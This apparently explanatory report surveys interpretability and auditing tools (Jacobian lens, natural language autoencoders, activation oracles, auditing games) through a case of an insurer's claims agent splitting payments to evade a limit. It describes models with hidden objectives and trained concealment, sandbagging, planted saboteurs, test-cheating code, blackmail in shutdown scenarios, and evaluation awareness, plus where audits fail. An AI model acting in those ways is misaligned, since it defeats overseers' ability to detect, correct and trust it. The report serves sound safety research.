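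Neurons are probably the easiest place for a host to start. Its staff can record which neurons are strongly active while the model refuses the burst-pipe claim, describe only those, and switch them off to see whether the refusal changes. The staff still need someone who knows how to design the experiment.

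## Can a model's activations be translated into plain language?

Neurons and features are identified only by numbers, so an investigator has to work out what each one means. Other methods take the activations at one position in a text and return a ranked list of words, a short description or the answer to a question. These are the easiest interpretability tools to use, but also the easiest to trust too much, because a wrong description can be as fluent as a right one.

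### The logit lens

Every language model already has a way to turn a vector into words. To score the tokens after the last layer, it rescales the residual-stream vector and multiplies it by a fixed matrix, *W*ᵤ. The logit lens applies the same step to the vector *h*ₗ from an earlier layer *l*:

logit lens(*h*ₗ) = softmax(*W*ᵤ norm(*h*ₗ))

Here norm is the rescaling, and softmax converts scores into probabilities. The result is a list of tokens ranked by the probability the model would assign them if it stopped at that layer.

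The logit lens works fairly well near the end of the model, where the vector is already close to its final form. It often fails in earlier layers, because the model may store a concept in a different direction from the one the output step uses. Suppose vectors have only two numbers, and the output step scores "date" by the first and "leak" by the second. If layer 30 represents the concept of a leak with the first number, a text about a leak gives *h* = (1, 0), and the logit lens wrongly returns "date".

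### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for this by measuring what small changes do. They work out how a tiny change to the vector at position *t* would alter the final vector at that position and at every later position *t′*. The table of these sensitivities is called a Jacobian. They average it over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

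*J*ₗ = average of ∂*h*(final, *t′*) / ∂*h*(*l*, *t*), for *t′* ≥ *t*

Jacobian lens(*h*ₗ) = softmax(*W*ᵤ norm(*J*ₗ*h*ₗ))

In the two-number example, suppose raising the first number at layer 30 by 0.01 raises the second number at the last layer by 0.02 on average, while later layers cancel the change to the first number. Then *J* turns (1, 0) into (0, 2), and the lens correctly returns "leak". The logit lens is the special case where *J* leaves the vector unchanged.

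Averaging removes what is specific to one prompt and leaves the model's general tendency to produce a word, either next or later in the text. Anthropic published outside researchers' responses to the paper as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). In his response, Neel Nanda illustrates why the later words matter with the example "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The model retrieves basketball as soon as it processes "Jordan", but "basketball" is very unlikely to be the next word, so a method limited to the next word can easily miss it. Nanda points out that versions of the Jacobian lens limited to the next token did only slightly better than the logit lens in the paper's tests.

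### What the J-space contains

The lens gives each token one direction at each layer. The J-space is the set of activations formed by adding a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. A real activation normally lies outside this set, and the nearest point inside it is called the activation's J-space component. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, this component never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in the activations. In roughly the first third of the layers, little of the lens's output is interpretable. From about 38% to 92% of the way through the model, it shows abstract concepts that often persist from one token to the next. In the last few layers, it mostly shows the token the model is about to write. The paper takes no position on whether models have experiences, although its title refers to a theory of human consciousness.

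The researchers swap concepts to find out what the J-space does. They measure how strongly an activation points along the directions for two tokens, then exchange the two values and leave everything else unchanged.

The researchers first tested verbal report by telling the model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered "Soccer", the lens showed "Soccer". When they replaced soccer with rugby in the model's activations, it answered "Rugby".

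To test deliberate control, researchers asked the model to copy a sentence about a crooked painting while silently working out 3² − 2. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic", then "nine", then "seven" at successively later layers, although the model wrote only the sentence. A concept appeared less often when the model was told to ignore it than when it was told to think about it, but more often than when it was given no instruction.

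The most useful results for an investigator concern reasoning that the model does not write out. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answered 8, and the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped spider for ant, the answer became 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, the swap produced the expected new answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21 reached the top of the lens's list first, then 42, then 49.

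The researchers also tested whether other parts of the activation would have worked as well. They found vectors for the concepts without using the lens, split each into its J-space component and the remainder, and swapped the two parts separately.

| What the researchers swapped | Chosen item among the model's five likeliest answers | Two-step answer changed as expected |
|---|---|---|
| Directions from the lens | 88% | 60% |
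| J-space component only | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder only | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder only, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The J-space component made up 6–7% of a vector's variance in the naming test and 10–15% in the two-step questions, but it produced most of the effect. This is strong evidence that the model uses this component for both tasks.

Nanda reproduced the core claims on an open-weight model, Qwen 3.6 27B, and finds the evidence on silent reasoning compelling, but one of the paper's controls gave less clear results on Qwen. This control tests whether the "spider" direction works only because it overlaps with the direction for "8". Gurnee and colleagues argue that it does not, since swaps of the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the network than swaps of the answer. On some of the Qwen prompts that Nanda examined, the two swaps worked about equally well.

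Reading the J-space may also recover some of what a model's written reasoning leaves out. Removing the ten strongest J-space directions at each position across a wide band of layers cut accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero. Accuracy on maths problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly. This suggests that the model holds intermediate results in the J-space when it doesn't write them down. Nobody has shown that the lens could make up for the shorter reasoning of a model like GPT-6 Astra, but the idea is worth testing.

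### What the lens misses

The lens can miss information that the model uses in routine work. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model answered "French" when asked to name the language and "Victor Hugo" when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. In another test, the model broke lines at the right width although no numbers appeared in the lens. Gurnee and colleagues warn that enough training could make a harmful behaviour equally automatic, and the lens might then not reveal it.

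The output is also a list of single tokens, with nothing to show how they relate. If the insurer's investigators saw "supervisor", "approved" and "fake" while the agent was writing a note, they could not tell whether the model represented the approval as fake or was processing a suspicious invoice that a supervisor had approved.

A word in the list may not correspond to a separate concept. After the model had read only the word "shark", the list included "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache suggest in their commentary that the figure of 25 active directions overstates how many ideas the J-space holds, because several words can describe one thing. In later tests with unrelated words, only about six were present at a time across the middle layers. An investigator who sees "fraud" in the list may therefore be seeing a word the model associates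 with a more innocent concept.

Nanda expects the lens to miss important things and to produce many false positives. He would use it to suggest explanations for strange behaviour, but thinks it less useful for confirming them. He is also wary of one of the paper's safety experiments. In a simulated office, Sonnet 4.5 learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, and in 71% of them it wrote that the scenario was a test. When the researchers removed J-space directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", it wrote this in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 runs.

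Nanda objects that the intervention may only stop the model from writing certain words, and that a model that has not written "this is a test" may then continue differently. He still expects some real effect, because the model did not attempt blackmail even in the original runs where it wrote no such suspicion. There were about 52 of these runs, and at the later rate of 13 in 180, nearly four attempts would be expected among them. The comparison is imperfect because these runs may have differed in other ways.

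An October 2026 refinement, the J++ lens, deals with some of the noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that the original lens gives equal weight to every position in its sample, including some with very noisy measurements. The J++ lens groups similar activations, calculates a separate Jacobian for each group and combines them with learned weights, which mostly serve to discard the bad groups. It also changes how the Jacobians are calculated and filters out spurious tokens. The new lens is still one matrix per layer, so anyone using the original can substitute it. In tests that its developers present as preliminary, it revealed intermediate steps more reliably than the original, though it still produces a list of separate tokens.

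### Training a model to describe activations

A natural language autoencoder describes a model's activations in whole sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) build one from two copies of the model being studied. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Like a sparse autoencoder, the system converts an activation into another form and back, but the intermediate form is text.

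If *z* is the verbalizer's description of activation *h*, and AR(*z*) is the vector the reconstructor builds from it, training reduces

loss = average of ‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖²

The reconstructor learns to predict the original activations from their descriptions through ordinary supervised training. The verbalizer trains by reinforcement learning and gets a higher reward when the reconstruction is closer to the original. The researchers report the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of the autoencoder's loss to the loss from always guessing the average activation. If the autoencoder's loss is 0.15 and guessing the average gives a loss of 0.5, the fraction is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

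This objective does not require the text to be readable. In early experiments, some verbalizers drifted into gibberish that the reconstructor could still use to rebuild the activations. The researchers therefore first train both copies on text written by Claude Opus 4.5. They give Opus a passage, ask it to list what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end, and pair that list with the real activation. After this training, the reconstructions explain 30–40% of the variance, and reinforcement learning raises that to 60–80%.

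The descriptions also become more informative during training. In five tests, the researchers knew something that the activations should contain and checked whether another model could recover it from the descriptions. Scores improved for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, though sometimes only slightly. On a classification test, the score for Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. The results don't show that these tasks require an autoencoder, because a language model that read the original text would probably do well on all five.

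In one example from Opus 4.6, the researchers repeated the earlier rhyming experiment, in which the first line of a couplet ends with "grab it", and took the activation at the end of that line. The verbalizer produced five short paragraphs. They said the text resembled "simple children's verse or nonsense poetry", probably about a rabbit that steals carrots, and suggested endings with "habit" and "rabbit". The model did finish the couplet with "rabbit". But the description also mentioned a "Foolish poetry!" heading, a request to fix a poem, and a line about painting in a white jacket, none of which were in the prompt.

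### How a description can be wrong

False details like these are common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model check the descriptions' claims about the original text. They found that a substantial share were false, and that this share stayed roughly the same throughout training. General claims about the subject were more reliable than names or quotations. For instance, one description correctly identified a passage about Korean historical records but named a source that the passage didn't mention.

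Such errors survive partly because training rewards the verbalizer for helping the reconstructor, and a false detail can do that. An invented heading such as "Foolish poetry!" may efficiently convey that the text is light verse. When the researchers deleted claims one at a time, removing a true claim generally harmed the reconstruction most, but removing a false claim on the right subject did more harm than removing an unrelated one. The differences were too noisy to identify which claims in a particular description were true.

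A good reconstruction proves that the description contains information about that particular activation, because the reconstructor receives only the description. The description could in principle carry this information in a private code rather than in the ordinary meaning of its words. There was little sign of this, because paraphrasing a description, reordering its points or translating it into French reduced the explained variance only slightly.

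A good reconstruction can still leave out the part of the activation that matters. If the J-space component accounts for less than 10% of the variance, a description that explains 70% could omit it entirely. Gurnee and colleagues' results suggest that this small component disproportionately affects what a model reports and how it reasons. The average error weights all variance equally, so it can't show whether a description includes what led to a decision.

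The verbalizer can also add a plausible interpretation that the activation doesn't represent. Suppose an activation from the insurer's agent represents a payment, a £1,000 limit and several instalments. A language model given those ideas might easily write that the agent is trying to evade the limit, and the reconstructor could still rebuild the activation from that description. The initial training might encourage this, since the verbalizer starts by imitating Claude's guesses about what a model is thinking. Investigators have no record of the model's intentions to check such a claim against, as they do for claims about the text.

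### How the researchers checked the descriptions

One way to check a description is to edit it and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. In the rhyming example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrot" with "cheese". They rebuilt activations from the original and edited descriptions, subtracted one from the other and used the difference to steer Opus 4.6. With strong enough steering, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house". This worked only about half the time, and some of the verses were odd.

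The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the steering might have just made that word more likely. Another experiment avoided this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, with a system prompt indicating that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model almost always gave an even one. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered with the difference. The model gave odd numbers much more often than when they steered with a random vector. The edit did not specify which number to write, so this is better evidence that the description captured something the model was using. But the original behaviour depended on small details of the setup, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public API.

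The researchers also rewrote 11 sets of test questions to make them more realistic, for instance by turning an exam question about a chemical compound into a message from someone in a laboratory. If the descriptions really reveal evaluation awareness, they should mention tests less often when a scenario looks more like ordinary use. Signs of awareness fell or stayed the same in all 11 sets, although several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

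In another comparison, they took 50 positions from each transcript and counted it as showing test awareness if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned an evaluation. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts met this standard, and in seven of those 10 the model never wrote that it was being tested. Only 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions met it, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Deployers who use this rule will get more false alarms as they check more positions. If 1 description in 1,000 wrongly mentions a test, about 5% of transcripts will have at least one such error among their 50 descriptions.

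The method failed on the blackmail test, where the descriptions revealed the model's suspicion of a test in fewer transcripts than the model's own writing did. The 50 random positions often missed the sentence that stated the suspicion, but even descriptions of activations next to that sentence did not mention a test. If a theme is missing from the descriptions, that is therefore weak evidence that the model did not represent it.

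Finally, the researchers compared the descriptions with results from other methods. Sparse autoencoder features generally agreed with the descriptions, though the features were usually broader than the claims they supported. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, attribution graphs supported one of the explanations and training data supported another. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate the method, so the agreement is encouraging but doesn't show how often an explanation would pass the same checks.

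### Asking a question instead

An investigator often has a specific question and doesn't want to read a long description that may not answer it. LatentQA, developed by Pan and colleagues, trains a model to answer questions about activations. Its training examples come from conversations in which an instruction determines some feature of the reply, such as a instruction to discuss quantum mechanics. Each example pairs activations from the conversation with a question whose answer follows from the instruction. Karvonen and colleagues call models of this kind activation oracles. They found that an oracle answers better if it is first trained on more general tasks, such as reconstructing text from an activation.

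Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned their verbalizers for Opus 4.6 into oracles. These did better than a copy of Opus with no earlier training on activations, but earlier training on reproducing the preceding text often worked about as well and took fewer resources. Rewording a question could raise or lower an oracle's score by 10%. When asked about a model's answer to a question on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle confidently described an unrelated plan to make brand names memorable.

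The question itself can also influence the oracle's answer. If investigators ask whether the claims agent was trying to avoid its payment limit, an oracle may answer yes because the question makes that answer plausible. A verbalizer's description that mentions the limit unprompted is better evidence, although these descriptions can also contain fabrications.

The simplest alternative is to ask the model. Models have some ability to report their internal states. When Gurnee and colleagues added the direction for a word such as "lightning" to Sonnet 4.5's activations and told it that someone might have implanted a thought, it named the right word in just over half of trials. But Dehaene and Naccache point to earlier Anthropic research in which a model's explanation of how it had added two numbers had little to do with how it got the answer.

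A model asked afterwards why it did something can also reread the whole conversation and work out an explanation it did not have when it acted, or it may lie. An activation reader has less opportunity to reconstruct events, since it usually receives one activation at a time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think an activation reader may report honestly even when the model it describes would not, because the reader's training rewards complete descriptions. This is plausible, but they have not tested it thoroughly enough for anyone to rely on it. API customers have no activations to translate, so the only one of these methods they can use is asking the model.

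### What a host can use, and what it costs

A company that hosts open weights can start without training anything. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released trained autoencoders for several popular open models, along with their training code, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey released their improved lenses and code. Neuronpedia, a public website, lets people try both kinds of reader on some open models in a browser. The insurer's staff could use the site to learn what the output looks like, but they should not enter real claim files.

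If no lens exists for its model, the insurer can make one cheaply. Nanda found that ten prompts of 128 tokens were enough for a usable lens. Each prompt requires one backward pass for every number in the activation vector. For a model with 27 billion weights and vectors of 5,000 numbers, ten prompts require 50,000 passes, which would cost about $2 at the processor price and speed used for sparse autoencoders above. A thousand such prompts would cost about $200.

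If the vocabulary has 150,000 entries, running the lens at one layer would add about 3% to the computation for each token. Ranking every word at all 60 layers would take more computation than running the model. For live monitoring, the insurer could instead check only a few words, such as "fake" and "secret", which takes no more computation than running the same number of linear probes. The insurer would still have to measure how often this raises false alarms on its own traffic.

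Natural language autoencoders are much more expensive. The reinforcement-learning stage for Gemma 3 27B took 16 processors a day and a half, or about $1,700 at $3 per processor-hour. Each description is about 500 tokens long. At $1 per million tokens, describing every position in a 5,000-token claim file would cost about $2.50, and doing the same for 20,000 documents a day, each 1,000 tokens long, would cost $10,000 a day. The method is practical for investigating selected incidents but not for monitoring all traffic.

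It would be useful for investigating the weekend when the agent split 60 payments. Investigators could choose 20 positions around each decision and collect five descriptions of each position, for about $3 in total. They should do the same for claims the agent handled correctly, because its instructions include the payment limit and descriptions of ordinary claims will probably mention it too. If avoiding the limit comes up repeatedly in descriptions of the split payments but not in the others, the investigators have a hypothesis worth testing.

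They could then remove the limit from the instructions and rerun the same claims. If the descriptions still mention avoiding the limit, the verbalizer is probably inventing the motive. If they don't, the investigators can restore the limit, steer against the corresponding direction and see whether the agent stops splitting payments. If they have fine-tuned the model, they should first check the verbalizer on texts whose contents they know. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that autoencoders seemed to work across fine-tuned versions of a model, but did not study this carefully.

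## Do these tools find faults that were planted on purpose?

Investigators have no record of a model's motives to check their tools against, but researchers can create one by training a model to have a known fault. They call this a model organism, after the animals that biologists breed to have a particular disease. In an auditing game, one team trains the model organism, and other teams look for the fault without knowing what it is.

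An auditing game is the nearest thing the field has to a test with a known answer. If auditors examine an ordinary model and report nothing, they may have missed a fault, or there may have been none. In a game, the team that planted the fault can check the auditors' report against it. The hint experiments on written reasoning also had a known answer, but the researchers knew which influence to look for. An auditing game also tests whether investigators can work out what to look for.

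### Anthropic's game of 2025

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published their game in March 2025, and several later games build on it. Their organism was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with an unusual kind of sycophancy. Developers often train models using a reward model, a separate model that scores answers in place of a human judge. The organism had learned to do whatever it believed reward models score highly, whether or not this helped the user.

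Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later used the same organism, describe how it acquired this aim. It was first trained on text that included synthetic documents about an invented research paper, supposedly from the University of Oxford. The paper listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, but others could hurt people, such as a dislike of answers that tell users to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so. The other five serve as a check, because a model that also exploits them has probably learned the general aim as well as the 47 separate habits.

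An auditor who asks for enough recipes may soon notice that the model adds chocolate, but it is much harder to discover that the chocolate and the missing medical advice have the same cause, a hidden objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams of people tried to find this objective and three succeeded.

That result is less informative about interpretability than it seems. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that earlier successes with this organism depended crucially on access to its training data. Experiments with automated auditors show that an interpretability tool can provide such access. The auditors succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the organism's own data, but failed with one whose training text left out the Oxford documents. An autoencoder trained on those documents can learn a feature for their subject, and looking up the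 passages that activate the feature then leads straight to the documents. The tool may be doing little more than searching for incriminating text. A developer can search its own training data without such a tool, while a company that hosts open weights seldom has the data.

People also can't replay an auditing game once they know the answer, whereas automated auditors can start afresh every time. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (Bricken et al., July 2025) reported that a single agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools solved the 2025 game 13% of the time. The agent tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Four independent runs would have had a 43% chance of including at least one success (1 − 0.87⁴), so if the researchers pooled many more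 than four, the combining agent must have passed over some correct reports.

### Succeeding without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into sentences, would let an auditor succeed without the data. They built an agent on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chosen because it had not learned about the 2025 game, and gave it different combinations of tools. This time they trained both the sparse autoencoder and the natural language autoencoder on general text without the Oxford documents. To win, an agent had to do more than list the organism's habits; it had to establish that the organism had learned that these habits were documented flaws in reward models.

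| Training data the agent could search | With a natural language autoencoder | With a sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | Agents could find the root cause | No reliable gain |
| Early training text only, including the Oxford documents | No gain, since searching already worked well | No reliable gain |
| All of it | More wins | No reliable gain |

In a typical case where the agent succeeded without training data, it asked the model for a recipe, got one that included chocolate, and read descriptions of the model's activations across the answer. Some described the chocolate as an instance of known reward-model biases. The sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea of reward-model bias, so the agent could use it to confirm the habit but not to explain it.

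Agents that could search only the early training text did better than those that could search everything. The agents with full access seemed to assume that misalignment comes from the later stages of training, and they spent most of their time searching the later data. An auditor of a real model could easily make the same assumption.

The result is promising for anyone who has a model's weights but not its data. But it concerns one model with one planted fault, and the researchers had help from earlier work, which had located a feature for reward-model bias at the layer where they trained the autoencoder. Autoencoders trained at a later layer, two-thirds of the way through the model, revealed individual biases but no reference to reward models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would have to guess the layer or pay to train several autoencoders.

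It is also unclear whether the descriptions reflect the activation or the training of the part that writes them. That part starts as a copy of the organism, so it has also learned from the Oxford documents and may be drawing on them when it calls the chocolate a known bias. This makes no difference to an auditor who only wants to find the fault, but it would matter a great deal to the insurer's investigators, who want to know what the agent represented when it split a payment.

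### Fifty-six models with fourteen faults

Results from one organism cannot show whether a tool works in general. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore planted each of 14 faults in Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, in four ways, which gave them 56 organisms. One fault is constant flattery, and another is a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. With a third, the model responds to impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the answers the tests expect and presenting it as a complete solution.

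Half of the organisms learned their fault from chat transcripts that demonstrate it, and the other half from 40,000 synthetic documents that describe a model with the fault. Many of the organisms then revealed the fault when asked, so the researchers trained them to reveal it less. They trained half on example answers that did not reveal the fault. For the rest they used KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), which also penalised answers that did.

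The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. It could chat with the organism and usually had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the fault. It examined every organism 16 times with each tool.

Three of the tools change how the auditor prompts the organism. With prefilling, the auditor writes the opening words of the organism's answer. With user sampling, it has the organism write the user's next message. With text completion, it drops the chat format and has the organism continue raw text. Each tool also has a version in which a helper model writes many varied inputs, runs them all and returns the results.

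| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
| Text completion with a helper model | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The top score of 58.0% depends heavily on how the researchers made the organisms. Text completion with a helper found the fault in about 85% of runs on organisms trained on documents, which tend to reproduce such documents when they continue raw text. Half the organisms were trained on documents and half on transcripts, so the method's average on the transcript half must have been about 31%.

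White-box tools also helped most on the easiest organisms. Five such tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for organisms trained on documents without a penalty for confessing. On the equivalent organisms trained on transcripts, the rate was about 34% with or without the tools. The tools lowered the rate by three to four percentage points when training had penalised confessions. Activation oracles, which answer questions about activations, were among the strongest of the five, while sparse autoencoders and the logit lens gave little overall benefit on any type of organism. The study predates Anthropic's paper on natural language autoencoders and does not include them.

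An average can hide cases where a tool helped a great deal. One organism expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when discussing particular laws. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. But it found it in 15 runs using prefilling with a helper model, a method that needed no access to activations. Another organism gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. None of the white-box tools helped the agent find that fault, but user sampling with a helper exposed it in nearly every run, because the organism invented users who said they worked there.

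The faults were hardest to find in organisms that had been trained on transcripts and penalised for confessing. Agents found them in 22.2% of runs on average, and no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. With 224 runs per tool, chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

### When good evidence does not help

Some tools revealed evidence of the fault when the researchers tested them alone, but did not help the agent find it. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap.

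The agent often made little use of the tool. It never tried plain text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. With prefilling, it often supplied opening words that the organism would probably have written anyway. The helper versions do well largely because the agent doesn't have to decide what to try.

A tool can also distract the agent from better methods. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the organism about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them used those questions to follow up ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. Steering towards honesty made organisms confess to faults they did not have, and the agents spent their time investigating these confessions.

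An agent can look at the right evidence and still not think of the right explanation. For the organism that cheats on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This led the agent to ask general questions about puzzles and code, when it needed to set an impossible problem and see what the organism did. Another organism grew peppier as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agents mistook it for sycophancy.

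A stronger agent or an experienced person might do better with the same evidence, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the tool's design may matter less as agents improve. For now, a deployer should discount any claim based on testing a tool by itself. The insurer would learn more by giving the tool to the staff who will use it and counting how many planted faults they find with and without it.

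### False alarms

Every model in AuditBench has a planted fault, so the benchmark cannot measure how often an auditor would report a fault in a model that has none. The scoring is also lenient about false positives, because an agent can succeed with one correct guess and nine wrong ones.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that the UK's AI Security Institute and its partners ran with five models. Two were sandbagging, meaning that they deliberately underperformed, and three were sound. The team that made the models gave some of the sound ones odd but harmless habits, such as using double negatives, to confuse the auditors.

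The auditors first worked without training the models, relying mostly on transcripts and on prompts meant to raise performance. They wrongly flagged all three sound models and missed one of the sandbaggers. Deception probes correctly pointed to the missed sandbagger, but the double negatives also triggered the probes, and the auditors did not trust them enough to rely on them. One of the sound models they flagged was a copy of their trusted reference model with added layers that did nothing.

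The auditors' most effective method was to fine-tune a model on one correct answer to a test question, which could sharply raise a sandbagger's score on that test. This exposed the sandbagger they had missed and cleared one of the sound models. They still flagged the other two sound models, and they dropped their suspicion of the second sandbagger after running out of time to train it on the relevant test. Later analysis showed that training on one example restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. But it sometimes improved sound models too, so a higher score does not prove that a model was holding back.

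The method raised false alarms on two of three sound models, but three models are too few to estimate a rate. The result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate anywhere from about 9% to 99%. Anyone hosting an open-weight model could still use the method for the more modest purpose of making sure that the model performs at its best in a test, whether or not it was sandbagging before.

### From planted faults to real ones

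Planting a fault can leave marks that a real fault would not. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 organisms that other researchers and they themselves had made by fine-tuning on a narrow subject. They ran each organism and the model it came from on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens:

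*δ*ⱼ = average of (*h*ⱼ after fine-tuning − *h*ⱼ before fine-tuning)

Here *h*ⱼ is the activation vector at position *j* in a middle layer. *δ* revealed a great deal about the subject of each organism's fine-tuning, even though the web texts have nothing to do with it. This suggests that fine-tuning changed more than how the model handles that subject. For an organism trained on false facts about baking cakes, the words closest to *δ* included "culinary". Another had learned to give risky financial advice. When the researchers steered it with *δ* and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about high-growth stocks.

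An agent with this information identified the general subject of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models, and it did over 30 times better on specific details. This was probably because every training example shared a subject, so the organism could fit them all with a constant bias towards that subject. Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the trace, although some organisms then learned the intended fault less well.

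Ordinary training covers thousands of subjects, and a fault that emerges from it may leave no such constant trace. An auditor also wouldn't know which two versions of the model to compare. The method is still useful to a host that buys a fine-tuned version of a public model. If a software firm sold the insurer a claims model based on Llama, the insurer could download the original and compare the two. The comparison requires running only 50,000 tokens of text through each model, and it could reveal training on a subject unrelated to claims.

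Detection rates from these games could be too low as well as too high, because some planted faults may be harder to find than accidental ones. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their organisms to keep quiet about their faults, whereas a fault that arises by accident may come with no such training. The sandbagging models had learned to underperform directly, so they didn't need to reason about it in writing, where a monitor might catch them. On the other hand, Taylor and colleagues think their sandbaggers may have been easier to restore to full performance than a model that underperforms for reasons of its own.

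Nobody knows how these differences balance out, so a 58% success rate on planted faults is not an estimate of the success rate on real ones, nor an upper or lower limit on it. A clean audit should lower one's estimate of the chance that a fault exists, but these games don't show by how much. They are better evidence of a tool's weaknesses. If a tool often misses planted faults that the people who planted them can describe in one sentence, there is little reason to trust it to find faults that nobody has thought of.

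### Harder organisms

Researchers can answer part of this criticism by building organisms that resemble real cases more closely. AuditBench did this by training models on transcripts and penalising confessions, and nearly every tool that had worked on easier organisms failed on these. Mixing ordinary text into the training data, as Minder and colleagues did, removes another giveaway. Anthropic has also published an open copy of the organism from its 2025 game so others can test new tools on it.

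Easier organisms are also useful. In January 2026, Anthropic ran a blind test of a lighter version of the audit it performs before releasing a model. A person worked with an automated agent to pick out three saboteurs from five models. The saboteurs would delete data or break code when Anthropic's own staff used them, but nobody had trained them to hide it. Anthropic concluded that the audit can catch an overt saboteur. Any such audit should be able to do at least this, and a developer whose audit failed such a test would have to fix it before relying on it.

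The main limitation is that somebody has to choose each fault, and harder organisms will not change that. If researchers and auditors have the same ideas about how models go wrong, the games will test only those ideas. Organisms whose faults emerge from broad training, without anyone specifying them, would be more realistic, but nobody would have a complete list of those faults to score the auditors against.

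A company that hosts open weights can run a small test of its auditors. The insurer could fine-tune one copy of its agent to favour a particular repair firm, mixing in plenty of ordinary claims to reduce the trace that the fine-tuning leaves, and fine-tune several other copies on ordinary claims alone. It could then give all the copies to its auditors without telling them how many were faulty. If the auditors missed the copy that favours the firm, or accused several sound ones, the insurer's risk committee should give little weight to their report on the real agent.

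## What has looking inside changed in real releases and investigations?

Developers deciding whether to release a model and investigators trying to explain something a model has done don't have a known answer to check against, as they would in an auditing game. Anthropic has used white-box methods for both purposes and published some of the results. So far, these methods have affected how much Anthropic trusts its own tests more than what it releases. In investigations, they have supplied hints, but most of the firm evidence has come from replaying an incident with something changed.

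### Evaluation awareness

A model shows evaluation awareness when it represents, in words or only in its activations, that somebody is testing it. Tests are often easy to recognise because they involve invented companies, unusually convenient documents or a moral dilemma in the first paragraph. Evaluation awareness distorts the results only if it changes how the model behaves. If the model behaves better when it suspects a test, the results will overstate how well it behaves the rest of the time.

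Suppose a model misbehaves in a share *m* of the cases where it suspects nothing, and never misbehaves when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in a share *s* of cases, then

misbehaviour rate = *m*(1 − *s*)

If *m* = 2%, a model that suspects a test in 80% of tests and 10% of real tasks would misbehave in 0.4% of tests and 1.8% of real tasks. The developer would underestimate real misbehavior by a factor of 4.5, and running more tests of the same kind would not help. The 80% and 10% figures are both within the ranges OpenAI published for how often its models wrote that they suspected a test.

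A test can also make a model look worse than it is, because a model that believes nothing around it is real may take risks it would otherwise avoid.

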